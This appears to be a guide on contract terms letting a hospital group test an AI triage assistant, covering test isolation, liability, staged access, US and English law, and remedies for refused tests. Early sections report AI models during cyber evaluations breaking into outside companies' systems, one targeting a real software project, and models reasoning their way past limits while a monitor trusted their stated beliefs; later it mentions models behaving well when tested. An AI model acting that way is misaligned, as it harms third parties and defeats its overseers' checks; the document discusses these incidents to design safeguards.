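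The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an independent testing company. The environment should have had no internet connection, and the models were told it had none, but a configuration error had left one open. Neither company knew this, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

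OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face nine days before Anthropic's first announcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, a law firm's alert, cautioned that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed the risk was no longer hypothetical. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had reported.

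Government testers had trouble too. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried and failed to attack a real software project during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so better configuration alone would not have prevented the attempt.

The hospital group is unlikely to run tests like these, in which models were told to break into computer systems with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Counting low ratings on past cases doesn't put outsiders at risk. But testers who try to make the assistant cancel appointments or send letters are asking it to do something harmful, so they need similar precautions on a smaller scale.

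#### Isolation, authorisation and stopping rules

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the evaluations have resumed under new conditions. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, many of which would also work as contract terms.

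By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and the testers should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, so the hospital group should require two. The integrator can remove the assistant's access to email and referral letters, and a separate network rule can block anything still sent out. Sending a harmless test letter beforehand would show whether these barriers work.

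The developer's permission to attempt misuse does not authorise the testers to enter anyone else's system, which only that system's owner can do. The clause should list the systems and actions the test covers, and the testers should include those limits in the assistant's instructions. Anthropic recommends writing them as commands, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access", because a description can be wrong, as it was in Irregular's environment. The testers should also confirm that the task is possible within the limits, because an assistant that cannot reach its target may look for another route.

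If the assistant goes beyond the agreed scope, an automatic monitor should end the run and alert a person. The contract should also name someone on each side who can stop the test immediately, require the parties to find the cause before restarting, and set a deadline for warning anyone affected. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and notified the three organisations four days later. For a hospital test, 24 hours would be a better limit, since a doctor might act on a false referral the same day.

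Somebody also has to read the logs after a test that appears to have gone well. The January incident went undiscovered until August.

#### Who pays for the harm

Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's error. Anthropic, whose models had also run in Irregular's environment, said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Neither statement determines who would have to compensate an injured outsider.

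A contract cannot fully determine this either, because the outsider has not signed it and may sue whichever party seems easiest to hold responsible. Suppose the integrator forgets to disconnect the referral system, and a clinic loses €400,000 dealing with thousands of false letters. The clinic recovers all of it from the hospital group. If the contract limits the integrator's liability to its annual fee of €150,000, the group can reclaim only that much and bears the remaining €250,000, even though the integrator made the mistake.

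The contract should therefore set a separate, higher liability limit for harm to outsiders during testing. It can make each party responsible for what it controls. The evaluator would pay for failures in its own environment, the integrator for connections it had promised to disable but left on, and the hospital group for tests it ordered outside the agreed scope. If two safeguards fail at once, a fixed split of the costs would avoid a long argument about which failure mattered more.

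These promises are worth little if the party that made them can't pay. A university laboratory may have no insurance for this kind of loss, and a policy designed to cover attacks on the policyholder may not cover harm that the policyholder's own test causes. Before the first test, each party should get written confirmation from its insurer that its policy covers harm to outsiders from an authorised test of an AI system.

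### The supplier's case for refusal

A supplier can accept all these precautions and still object to the test. Its argument has three premises:

1. A deep test exposes secrets that are worth far more than the contract.
2. If one customer gets the right to a deep test, every customer will want it.
3. Documents can give the customer equal assurance without either problem.

The supplier concludes that it should provide documents and refuse the test.

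#### Exposure of secrets

Suppliers often see audits as an indirect way to get their trade secrets, according to *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide by ThoughtRiver, which sells contract-review software. That fear is reasonable when a tester wants the model's weights or the integrator's full instructions. It is much less reasonable when the tester only submits cases and records the ratings, because the integrator already shows such ratings to every nurse who uses the assistant.

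Even very deep access can be acceptable to a developer. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. But Anthropic agreed to admit a well-known evaluator, which doesn't show that it would, or should, admit whatever laboratory a hospital chose.

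Evaluators that hold secrets are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A small laboratory with less experience could easily be more vulnerable.

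The developer therefore has good reason to protect its secrets by insisting on an approved evaluator and keeping the weights on its own machines, for example in a secure enclave. The risk to secrets does not justify refusing a test that reveals only outputs.

#### The same right for every customer

The time needed for many tests can be a serious problem for a small supplier. If each of an integrator's 80 hospital customers requires a test that takes an engineer three days, one round of tests takes 240 days, which is more than one engineer works in a year.

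But after a model change, most of those customers have the same questions, and they could answer them together with a pooled test like the ones banks can use. If the contract allowed deeper access only when there was evidence of a problem, that would also limit the number of requests. If the same problem appeared at all 80 hospitals, the integrator would have to investigate it anyway.

#### Documents instead of tests

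Anthropic's own reports are good evidence against the claim that documents give equal assurance. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as intended). It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

Anthropic had changed its view by 9 September, after its researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activations. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on the models' stated beliefs.

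A customer that relied on the July report would have underestimated the problem for six weeks. The report was detailed and came from the company with the best access to the models, but documents can only describe what somebody has already looked for, so the mistake can be explained without assuming bad faith. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

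Documents are better than tests for some other questions. Running triage cases can't show whether the integrator's staff have read patients' records without permission, but an access log might. The supplier is right to ask a customer to start with documents, provided the customer can go further when the documents aren't enough to settle its question.

### A precedent from software licences

Software companies have long reserved the right to inspect how customers use their products. A dispute between Oracle, a database company, and Mars, the confectionery company, shows how such a right can extend further than the customer thought it had agreed to. In that case the supplier audited the customer, which is the reverse of an evaluation right.

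Oracle's contract with Mars let Oracle audit Mars's "use of the Programs" once a year at its own expense. The audit had to take place during business hours and could not "unreasonably interfere" with Mars's business. Mondaq's *More analysis of the Mars vs Oracle case*, written by lawyers who act for Oracle's customers, reproduces the clause.

Oracle began what it called a licence review of Mars in September 2014. Mars ran some of its systems on VMware, software that can move programs from one physical server to another. Oracle asked about servers that did not run its software and staff who did not use it. Its lawyer argued that Oracle's programs counted as installed "on any processors where the programs are available for use", according to a court exhibit quoted in Mondaq's *VMware virtualization and the Oracle audit*. On that reading, Mars needed licences for every server VMware could move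 Oracle's database to. Mars replied that servers without Oracle's software were not evidence that it used the software and were outside the audit.

Mars nevertheless supplied 233,089 pages of documents between 13 May and 2 September 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe*. That is about 2,000 pages a day. CIO's *What does an Oracle audit look like* reports that Mars said it paid for this itself, although the clause required Oracle to pay for audits. Oracle still accused Mars of unreasonable delay and of refusing the review, and threatened to end the licence.

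Mars sued in a San Francisco court in October 2015, and the case ended in December without a ruling on what the clause allowed. Computer Weekly reports that the companies settled out of court. CIO, which received no comment from either company, reports only that a settlement was likely.

No court decided who was right, so the case sets no precedent, and most of the public account comes from Mars's filings or from people who advise Oracle's customers. It is still a useful warning about drafting, because the parties disagreed about the word "use", which defined what could be audited. A right to test "the AI system" could cause the same dispute if the hospital group wanted to examine a model that the integrator had installed as a backup but never connected to the assistant. The drafters should specify whether the clause covers backups and planned replacements.

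The words "unreasonably interfere" didn't prevent a demand that produced hundreds of thousands of pages. A numerical limit would have worked better. The hospital group could promise to request no more than 40 hours of the integrator's staff time for an ordinary test. Any further help would require the integrator's consent.

Bargaining power may be different in an evaluation dispute. Oracle could threaten to withdraw software that Mars relied on. A hospital group has no comparable threat against a developer, though it might put a small integrator out of business by suspending a large contract. A customer can also misuse an inspection, for example by demanding an expensive test to get a lower price. The integrator therefore needs limits on the customer's inspection rights, just as Mars needed limits on Oracle's.

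### Documents first, deeper tests later

A graduated clause starts with the least intrusive inquiry that could answer the customer's question. As a compromise on audits of AI suppliers, ThoughtRiver suggests one audit a year by an auditor whom both parties accept and who promises confidentiality. The audit would exclude the model's design and the sources of its training data unless there is evidence of a breach.

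Requiring evidence of a breach before an evaluation is too strict. The assistant could underrate patients with sepsis without breaching the contract if the integrator never promised a particular accuracy for them. The hospital group should need only reasonable evidence of a problem that affects safety or the agreed use, as in the following scheme.

| Stage | What the hospital group may require | What it must show first |
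|---|---|---|
| Documents | Change logs, test reports and answers to written questions | Nothing, up to four times a year |
| Outputs | A test on cases of its own choosing, in an isolated copy | An event listed in the schedule of triggers |
| Components | The same cases with the integrator's filters off, and access to its instructions | An unexplained result or incident that the outputs alone cannot explain |
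| Model internals | An examination on the developer's machines by an approved evaluator | Evidence that the fault probably lies in the model and could cause serious harm |

Some events should let the group skip a stage. If a patient has died after a low rating, the group should not have to wait ten days for written answers before testing the assistant. Each examination should end once the group has answered the question that justified it, so that a suspected fault in handling sepsis does not lead to a general search of the integrator's business.

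Before signing, the integrator should get the developer to approve the laboratories on the agreed list, at least for tests of model internals. Otherwise the group may discover only after a serious fault appears that the developer won't admit any of the laboratories.

Different findings need different confidentiality rules. The group should receive the error rates and enough detail to decide whether to keep using the assistant. If the laboratory discovers a phrase that disables the safeguards, it should give the exact wording only to those who have to fix the weakness, but it can immediately tell the group that the weakness exists and how serious it is.

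The integrator could limit repeated tests by offering the group a result from another hospital. The group should accept it if the test covered the same model version and relevant settings and the report describes the method in full.

### The scheme at the hospital

Suppose nurses correct three low ratings in a month, all for patients with sepsis who arrived from care homes with a letter. The group first asks for documents. The integrator's change log shows a filter update two weeks earlier, but its test report shows no loss of accuracy.

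The group then runs 200 urgent past cases through the assistant, once with the care homes' letters and once without. The assistant underrates 18 patients when it has the letters and five when it doesn't. With the letters included and the filter off, it underrates six. The integrator finds that the updated filter has been deleting part of each letter, and fixes the filter. Nobody needs to examine the developer's model. If the assistant had still underrated 18 patients with every filter off, the group would have had good grounds to ask for a deeper test.

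This works because the fault left a visible pattern. A hidden phrase that makes the assistant ignore its instructions might never appear in the group's cases. A model might also behave well whenever it detects a test. In either case, the group may be able to get the evidence it needs to justify the deeper test only by running that test.

Anthropic's incidents partly support this objection. Its audits before release gave no warning, and one of its newer monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 incident, would have missed it because the monitor treated the environment as a simulation based on the model's written reasoning. But Anthropic first found the incidents by searching ordinary records of what the models had written and done, and the deeper analysis then changed its explanation of them. A customer with complete logs may therefore find enough evidence to justify a more intrusive test, even if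 the cause can't be determined from the logs.

It is better to allow some deep testing even without evidence of a problem. An independent evaluator could examine each major new model once and share its conclusions with every customer. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that some developers may accept this. Such an examination would still leave gaps. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of internal material.

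If the developer refuses even a shared examination, the hospital group should assume that the model may have faults the group's own tests cannot find. It can deny the assistant permission to cancel appointments and require a nurse to confirm every rating. Those limits would reduce the harm from a hidden fault without anyone having to prove it exists.

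## Enforcing the right when a test is refused or failed

Suppose the developer replaces the triage assistant's model, and the integrator refuses the hospital group's request to test the new version. If the contract has no evaluation clause, the group has to rely on general contract law, which judges and legislators developed mainly for the delivery of physical goods and for services that people perform.

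### What the law gives a customer without a clause

#### Inspection at delivery

Nearly every US state has enacted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales of goods. Section 2-513 lets a buyer inspect the goods before paying for or accepting them, at any reasonable place and time and in any reasonable manner. The buyer pays for the inspection but can recover the cost if the goods do not conform to the contract and the buyer rejects them. According to the official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Buyer's right to inspection of goods* (1965), even someone who buys boxed goods "as is" may inspect them, because the boxes may contain different merchandise altogether.

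This right is of little use to the hospital group, which accepted the assistant a year ago. The group could argue that a replacement model is a new delivery, but it would have to persuade a court.

The section also presumes that a method of inspection fixed by the parties is the only one, which can hurt customers that do have a clause. If the group's contract mentions only the 500 past cases, the integrator could argue that the group gave up every other kind of inspection. The clause should therefore say that its tests add to the customer's other rights.

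Section 2-515 is closer to an evaluation right. Once the parties are in dispute, either may "inspect, test and sample the goods", even if the other holds them, according to the New York State Senate's *Preserving Evidence of Goods in Dispute*. The party that wants the test has to give reasonable notice. But the section doesn't mention engineers, accounts, a test environment, or goods held by an outsider such as the developer.

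#### A demand for assurance

A worried buyer can also demand "adequate assurance" that the seller will perform. Under section 2-609, set out in the New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance* (2014), this works in four steps:

1. The buyer has reasonable grounds for insecurity about the seller's performance.
2. The buyer demands adequate assurance in writing.
3. While it waits, the buyer may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable, but it must still pay for what it has already received.
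4. If the seller gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days, it has repudiated the contract. The buyer may then cancel and claim damages.

The grounds can come from outside the buyer's own contract. The official comments published by the D.C. Council (1963) give the example of a buyer of precision parts who learns that the seller has delivered defective parts to other buyers with similar needs. The hospital group could therefore rely on another hospital's finding that the same assistant underrates sepsis.

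McDonald's used this right in 1969 against AMF, a manufacturer of computerised cash registers. McDonald's had ordered 23 registers, but the prototype in its busiest restaurant kept breaking down. McDonald's asked AMF to pause production until they had agreed on standards of performance and reliability. AMF proposed standards that would have let each register be out of order for 90 hours a year, and it had no working machine to show. McDonald's cancelled the orders. A federal appeals court upheld the cancellation in *AMF, Incorporated v. McDonald's Corporation* (Cummings, 1976). McDonald's had never put its demand in writing, but the court excused this because AMF had clearly understood the demand.

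The hospital group is in a weaker position than McDonald's because its nurses are already using the assistant, whereas McDonald's could wait for registers that AMF had not yet built. Section 2-609 also does not let the group choose the form of the assurance. The integrator might send the developer's published test results and a letter promising to watch for problems. According to the official comments, a promise from a seller of good repute can be enough for a minor defect, but words alone are not enough if the defect interferes with easy use of the goods. The group would therefore have a good argument if it already had evidence that the assistant was underrating patients, but a poor one if it only suspected this.

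According to a 1996 comment in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Right to adequate assurance of performance* (1965), a party that makes unreasonable demands may itself be in breach. If the group stopped paying because the integrator refused to run a test the contract never mentioned, the integrator might have a claim for damages. The comment also quotes a treatise's view that the statutory section sometimes merely prolongs "the minuet" between the parties.

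#### Why hosted software may fall outside these rules

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts as goods. *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb, 2015) explains that courts usually ask whether the contract's predominant purpose is to provide goods or services, and that the US Supreme Court has not settled the question for software.

Hosting makes it harder to decide whether the UCC applies to a software contract. In *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc* (2022), the university sued the supplier of its grant-application software after a bug counted some budget entries twice and pushed an application above the $3.75 million limit. The university lost the grant and claimed nearly $4.5 million. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin accepted that the software itself was a good. But because Kuali offered a version of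 it free, the court reasoned that the university was paying its $37,000 a year mainly for hosting and maintenance. It therefore treated the contract as one for services and did not apply the UCC. The contract excluded lost revenue and limited the university's remedy for a faulty product to termination and a refund of prepaid fees, and the university recovered nothing.

This reasoning would apply most directly to an assistant built on a model that anyone can download for free. If the model is available only from its developer, part of the price pays for the model itself, and the hospital group could argue that Kuali's case was different. It would still have to explain how it bought goods without receiving a copy of anything.

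Under amendments to the UCC that eleven states enacted in 2023, the rules that relate mainly to goods apply to the goods in a mixed contract for goods and services, even if services predominate (Sullivan, 2024, *New Law Amends the Uniform Commercial Code to Accommodate Emerging Technologies*). A hospital that bought a triage kiosk with its software subscription could probably inspect the kiosk under these rules, but they leave open whether the hosted assistant counts as goods.

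Outside Article 2, some courts apply a similar right to demand assurance, set out in section 251 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. Section 251 has no 30-day limit, and the customer must reasonably believe that a breach serious enough to end the contract is coming. In *Norcon Power Partners, L.P. v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1998, reproduced by FindLaw), New York's highest court allowed such a demand under a 25-year electricity contract. The buyer feared that the generator would be unable to repay credits expected to exceed $610 million.

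The court limited its ruling to complex, long-term commercial contracts in which the parties could not reasonably have foreseen and bargained for every safeguard. That limit could hurt the hospital group, because model replacements are common and an integrator could argue that any careful buyer would have negotiated a right to test them. New York's lower courts also disagree about whether the ruling covers only contracts that resemble sales of goods, according to Weil's *A Promise Plus a Right to Win a Lawsuit*.

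#### English law

Section 34 of the UK's *Sale of Goods Act 1979* gives a buyer a reasonable opportunity to examine goods when the seller delivers them. Like the American rule, it gives little help to a customer whose hosted system changes a year later. English judges have also doubted whether software supplied without a disk or other physical object counts as goods.

English law has no general right to demand assurance, as Reza Beheshti explains in *Anticipatory Breach of Contract* (2018). A customer can ask the supplier to confirm that it will perform, but silence ends the contract only if it shows clearly enough that the supplier does not intend to perform. A party's failure to confirm did have that effect in a shipping case, *The Pro Victor*, which Beheshti suggests may be the first English recognition of the American doctrine. An English hospital that stops paying after an unanswered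 letter therefore risks a court deciding that the silence did not end the contract.

### What US federal contracts add

The US government avoids some of this uncertainty by writing inspection rights into its contracts. Its general purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), contain two relevant clauses.

FAR 52.246-2, for fixed-price supplies, lets the government test supplies wherever and whenever practicable, including during manufacture. For tests on its premises, the contractor must provide reasonable facilities and assistance at no extra charge. A private buyer relying on section 2-513 is not promised this help. But the government's acceptance is generally final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, so this clause also mainly protects the buyer before acceptance.

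FAR 52.212-4 is more relevant to most AI products because it covers commercial services as well as goods. Paragraph (a) lets the government test what the contractor has tendered for acceptance and require it to correct defects at no extra cost. If correction is impossible, the government can seek a lower price. The government must act within a reasonable time after it found, or should have found, the defect, and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. The last requirement suits physical goods better than hosted models. If a developer updates its model every month, a contractor might argue that the defective item had changed before the government complained.

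Another paragraph lets the government end the contract if the contractor fails to provide adequate assurances on request. A federal agency therefore doesn't need to prove that its AI system qualifies as a good before demanding assurances. Any private customer can copy this term.

That is the long-standing wording, but the government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, and agencies have adopted new text through deviations. A contractor should therefore check the version in its own contract. GSA's separate clause on AI matters because neither FAR clause gives the government an ongoing right to test a system while it is in use.

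### Refusing, obstructing and failing

An evaluation clause can lead to three disputes. The integrator may *refuse* the test outright. It may *obstruct* the test by agreeing to it and then providing a slow account, an unresponsive engineer or a test copy that differs from the live assistant. Or the assistant may *fail* a fair test.

Refusing or obstructing a test breaches the duty to cooperate, however well the assistant performs. A failed test breaches the contract only if the integrator promised the level that the assistant missed. Otherwise, the hospital group can rely only on the consequences that the clause sets for failure. The following terms would suit the group, though the periods are illustrative.

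| Remedy | Test refused | Test obstructed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of use | Of the untested version | Of whatever the test could not cover | Immediately, if the failure affects safety |
| Time to put things right | Five working days to allow the test | Ten working days to repeat it properly | 30 days to correct the fault, then one retest |
| Price | Half of each payment held back until the test takes place | The same, plus the cost of the wasted test | A reduction while the fault remains |
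| Termination | If the refusal continues for 30 days | After a second obstructed test | If the retest fails |
| Damages | Hard to prove | Mainly staff time and the evaluator's fee | The cost of a replacement and other losses, up to any cap |
| Court order | Possible for a definite act, such as opening an account | Possible for logs or a missing item | Unlikely for repairs to a model |

Damages are weakest as a remedy when a test is refused, because the group has to prove what it lost. If the test would have shown that the assistant was safe, the group may have lost almost nothing. If it would have revealed a dangerous fault, the group cannot prove the fault without the test.

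Termination clauses need precise wording because courts may excuse minor failures. For contracts outside the UCC, Gottlieb cites *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 New York case in which a builder was not liable for installing a similar brand of pipe of equal quality. An integrator whose assistant narrowly missed the pass mark might likewise argue that it had substantially delivered what it promised. In the English case *Schuler v. Wickman* (1973), a contract made weekly sales visits a "condition", a word that normally lets the other party terminate for any breach, but the House of Lords would not allow termination over a few missed visits. The group should therefore state which failures let it terminate and after what notice, without relying on a label such as "condition" or "material breach".

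#### Why a court may not order the test

Courts hesitate to order a party to keep cooperating. This can make it hard to get an order to perform after a refusal, even though that seems the natural remedy for a group that wants the test more than the money. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open for the rest of its lease. The judges worried about repeated hearings over whether the company was complying, and about forcing a business to keep trading under threat of punishment for contempt of court. They were more willing to order a party to produce a definite result, because a court can check that once.

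If a court ordered the integrator to "cooperate fully with testing", the parties could argue about every late reply from its engineer. Ordering it to open a named account by Friday, with the same settings as the live assistant, would avoid those arguments. This is another reason for the contract to specify the integrator's help in numbers and dates. The group could also ask for an urgent order forbidding the integrator to delete the logs or the old version. That order is easier to supervise because the integrator only has to leave them alone.

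Even an urgent court order may take weeks, and nurses would be relying on an untested model in the meantime. The contract should therefore give the group a remedy it can use without going to court.

### Treating refusal as failure

The simplest solution is a contract term that counts a refused test as a failed one. The integrator then gains nothing by refusing a test to hide a bad result, and the group doesn't have to prove what the test would have found.

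Courts have long reasoned in a similar way. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Because the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality. A court might draw the same kind of inference against an integrator that blocks a test, but it does not have to, so an express term is safer for the group.

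The term still has to be fair. The integrator may miss a date for an innocent reason, such as a failure at the developer's data centre, so it should get written notice and a few days to allow the test before the refusal counts as a failure. It should also be able to object to a demand that goes beyond the contract, provided it allows the rest of the test in the meantime. The clause can list what counts as obstruction, such as supplying a test copy whose settings differ from the live assistant's, because comparing two configuration files is far quicker than proving bad intentions.

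When a test is refused, the contract should allow only remedies that make sense while the result is unknown. Suspending the new version is reasonable because its safety is uncertain. A payment of €500,000 for one late test would look like a punishment, and English and American courts may refuse to enforce sums out of proportion to the interest they protect. Withholding half the monthly fee until the test is done carries less risk of being unenforceable, because the integrator can recover the money by running the test it promised.

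The official comments to section 2-609 support this approach where the UCC applies. The parties may set the time for giving assurance and define adequate assurance in any commercially reasonable way, but the standards may not be arbitrary. The hospital group could define adequate assurance as a completed test that meets the agreed pass mark.

### Settling a disputed result

If the assistant fails, the integrator may say the cases were unfair or the scoring was wrong. A lawsuit over whether the assistant underrated nine patients or seven could last longer than the model stays in use. *Expert determination* is a quicker process in which the parties appoint a specialist to answer a technical question and agree in advance to accept the answer. For goods, Section 2-515 expressly allows the parties to make a third party's findings on the goods' condition binding in later litigation. Parties to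 a service contract can agree to the same thing.

The contract should limit the expert to deciding whether the assistant, tested by the agreed method, met the pass mark. English courts will generally hold the parties to the expert's decision even if it is mistaken, but not if the expert decided a different question. For example, if the contract defines the correct rating as the one agreed by two senior nurses, and the expert uses the patient's eventual diagnosis instead, the integrator could probably have the decision set aside.

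The expert needs the logs, the sealed cases and a deadline of perhaps ten working days. The losing party can pay the fee, or the parties can split it if each wins on some of the disputed cases. Any suspension should continue until the expert answers.

A court or arbitrator, not an expert, should decide whether the integrator must compensate an injured patient and whether a liability cap applies, because those questions require witnesses and legal argument. The court or arbitrator should take the test result as settled.

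### When the customer can't afford to stop

All these rights may have little effect if the hospital cannot work without the assistant. Suppose it handles 300 patients a day, and triage without it takes a nurse four minutes longer per patient. Suspending the assistant would then require another 20 nurse-hours a day. In January the group may be unable to find those nurses, and longer queues could themselves endanger patients. The integrator knows this, so it may not take a threat of suspension seriously.

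The group can make the threat of suspension more believable by limiting what it suspends. If the assistant fails only on sepsis, nurses can rate patients with signs of infection themselves and keep using the assistant for sprained ankles. They can also rate each patient before seeing the assistant's proposal. Working without the assistant for one shift a month would keep the nurses in practice and show how many extra staff a full suspension would need.

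Financial remedies are easier to use because they don't interrupt care. A customer that would never switch the system off in January can still withhold half a payment. But the amount has to matter to the integrator. Withholding €6,250 won't persuade it to pay €20,000 for continued access to an old model.

An *earlier version* that has passed its tests is the most useful fallback, because nurses can keep working almost as before. The clause should cover the old instructions and filters as well as the old model, because the model may behave differently with new ones. The old version may have security faults of its own, so the group should use it only temporarily.

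If the dispute cannot be settled, *exit terms* make termination possible. The integrator should continue the service at the current price for a fixed period, export the group's data in a format another supplier can use, and answer the new supplier's questions. Under some software contracts, a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. This would help with the integrator's own software, but the integrator can't deposit a model it only rents.

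### From a refused test to a remedy

Suppose the hospital group pays €12,500 a month and its contract includes all these terms. When the integrator reports that the developer has replaced the model, the group demands a full test. The integrator has arranged for the old model to remain available for six months.

A week later, the integrator declines the test and sends the developer's benchmark results, which show that the new model is better at medical questions. The group replies that these results don't cover its patients and gives the integrator five working days to allow the test. The integrator still refuses, which counts as a failed test. The assistant goes back to the old model, and the group holds back €6,250 from the next payment.

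The integrator then opens a test copy. After two days, the evaluator notices from the logs that the copy uses a longer reasoning setting than the live assistant. The clause lists this as obstruction, so the integrator pays for the two wasted days and restarts the test with the right setting. Once the second test is complete, the group releases the €6,250.

The 500 test cases include 50 urgent patients, and the assistant passes if it underrates the urgency of no more than four of them. It underrates nine with the new model and three with the old one. The integrator disputes three of the nine errors. The expert upholds one objection and removes that case, which leaves eight errors in 49 cases, or about 16%. The limit is 8%, so the new version stays out of use.

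The integrator has 30 days to correct the fault. It adds a rule that sends every confused patient with a fever straight to a nurse, but in a retest on new cases the assistant still underrates the urgency of six of 50 urgent patients. The group terminates the contract about 80 days after its first demand, which leaves it roughly 100 days on the old model to find another supplier.

The replacement costs €15,000 a month, €2,500 more than the old contract. If the old contract had 14 months left when the group switched, the extra cost is €35,000. The group can claim this if the integrator promised to meet the pass mark and the old contract doesn't exclude such losses. Under terms like Kuali's, the group could only terminate and recover prepaid fees, and it might have none because it pays monthly.
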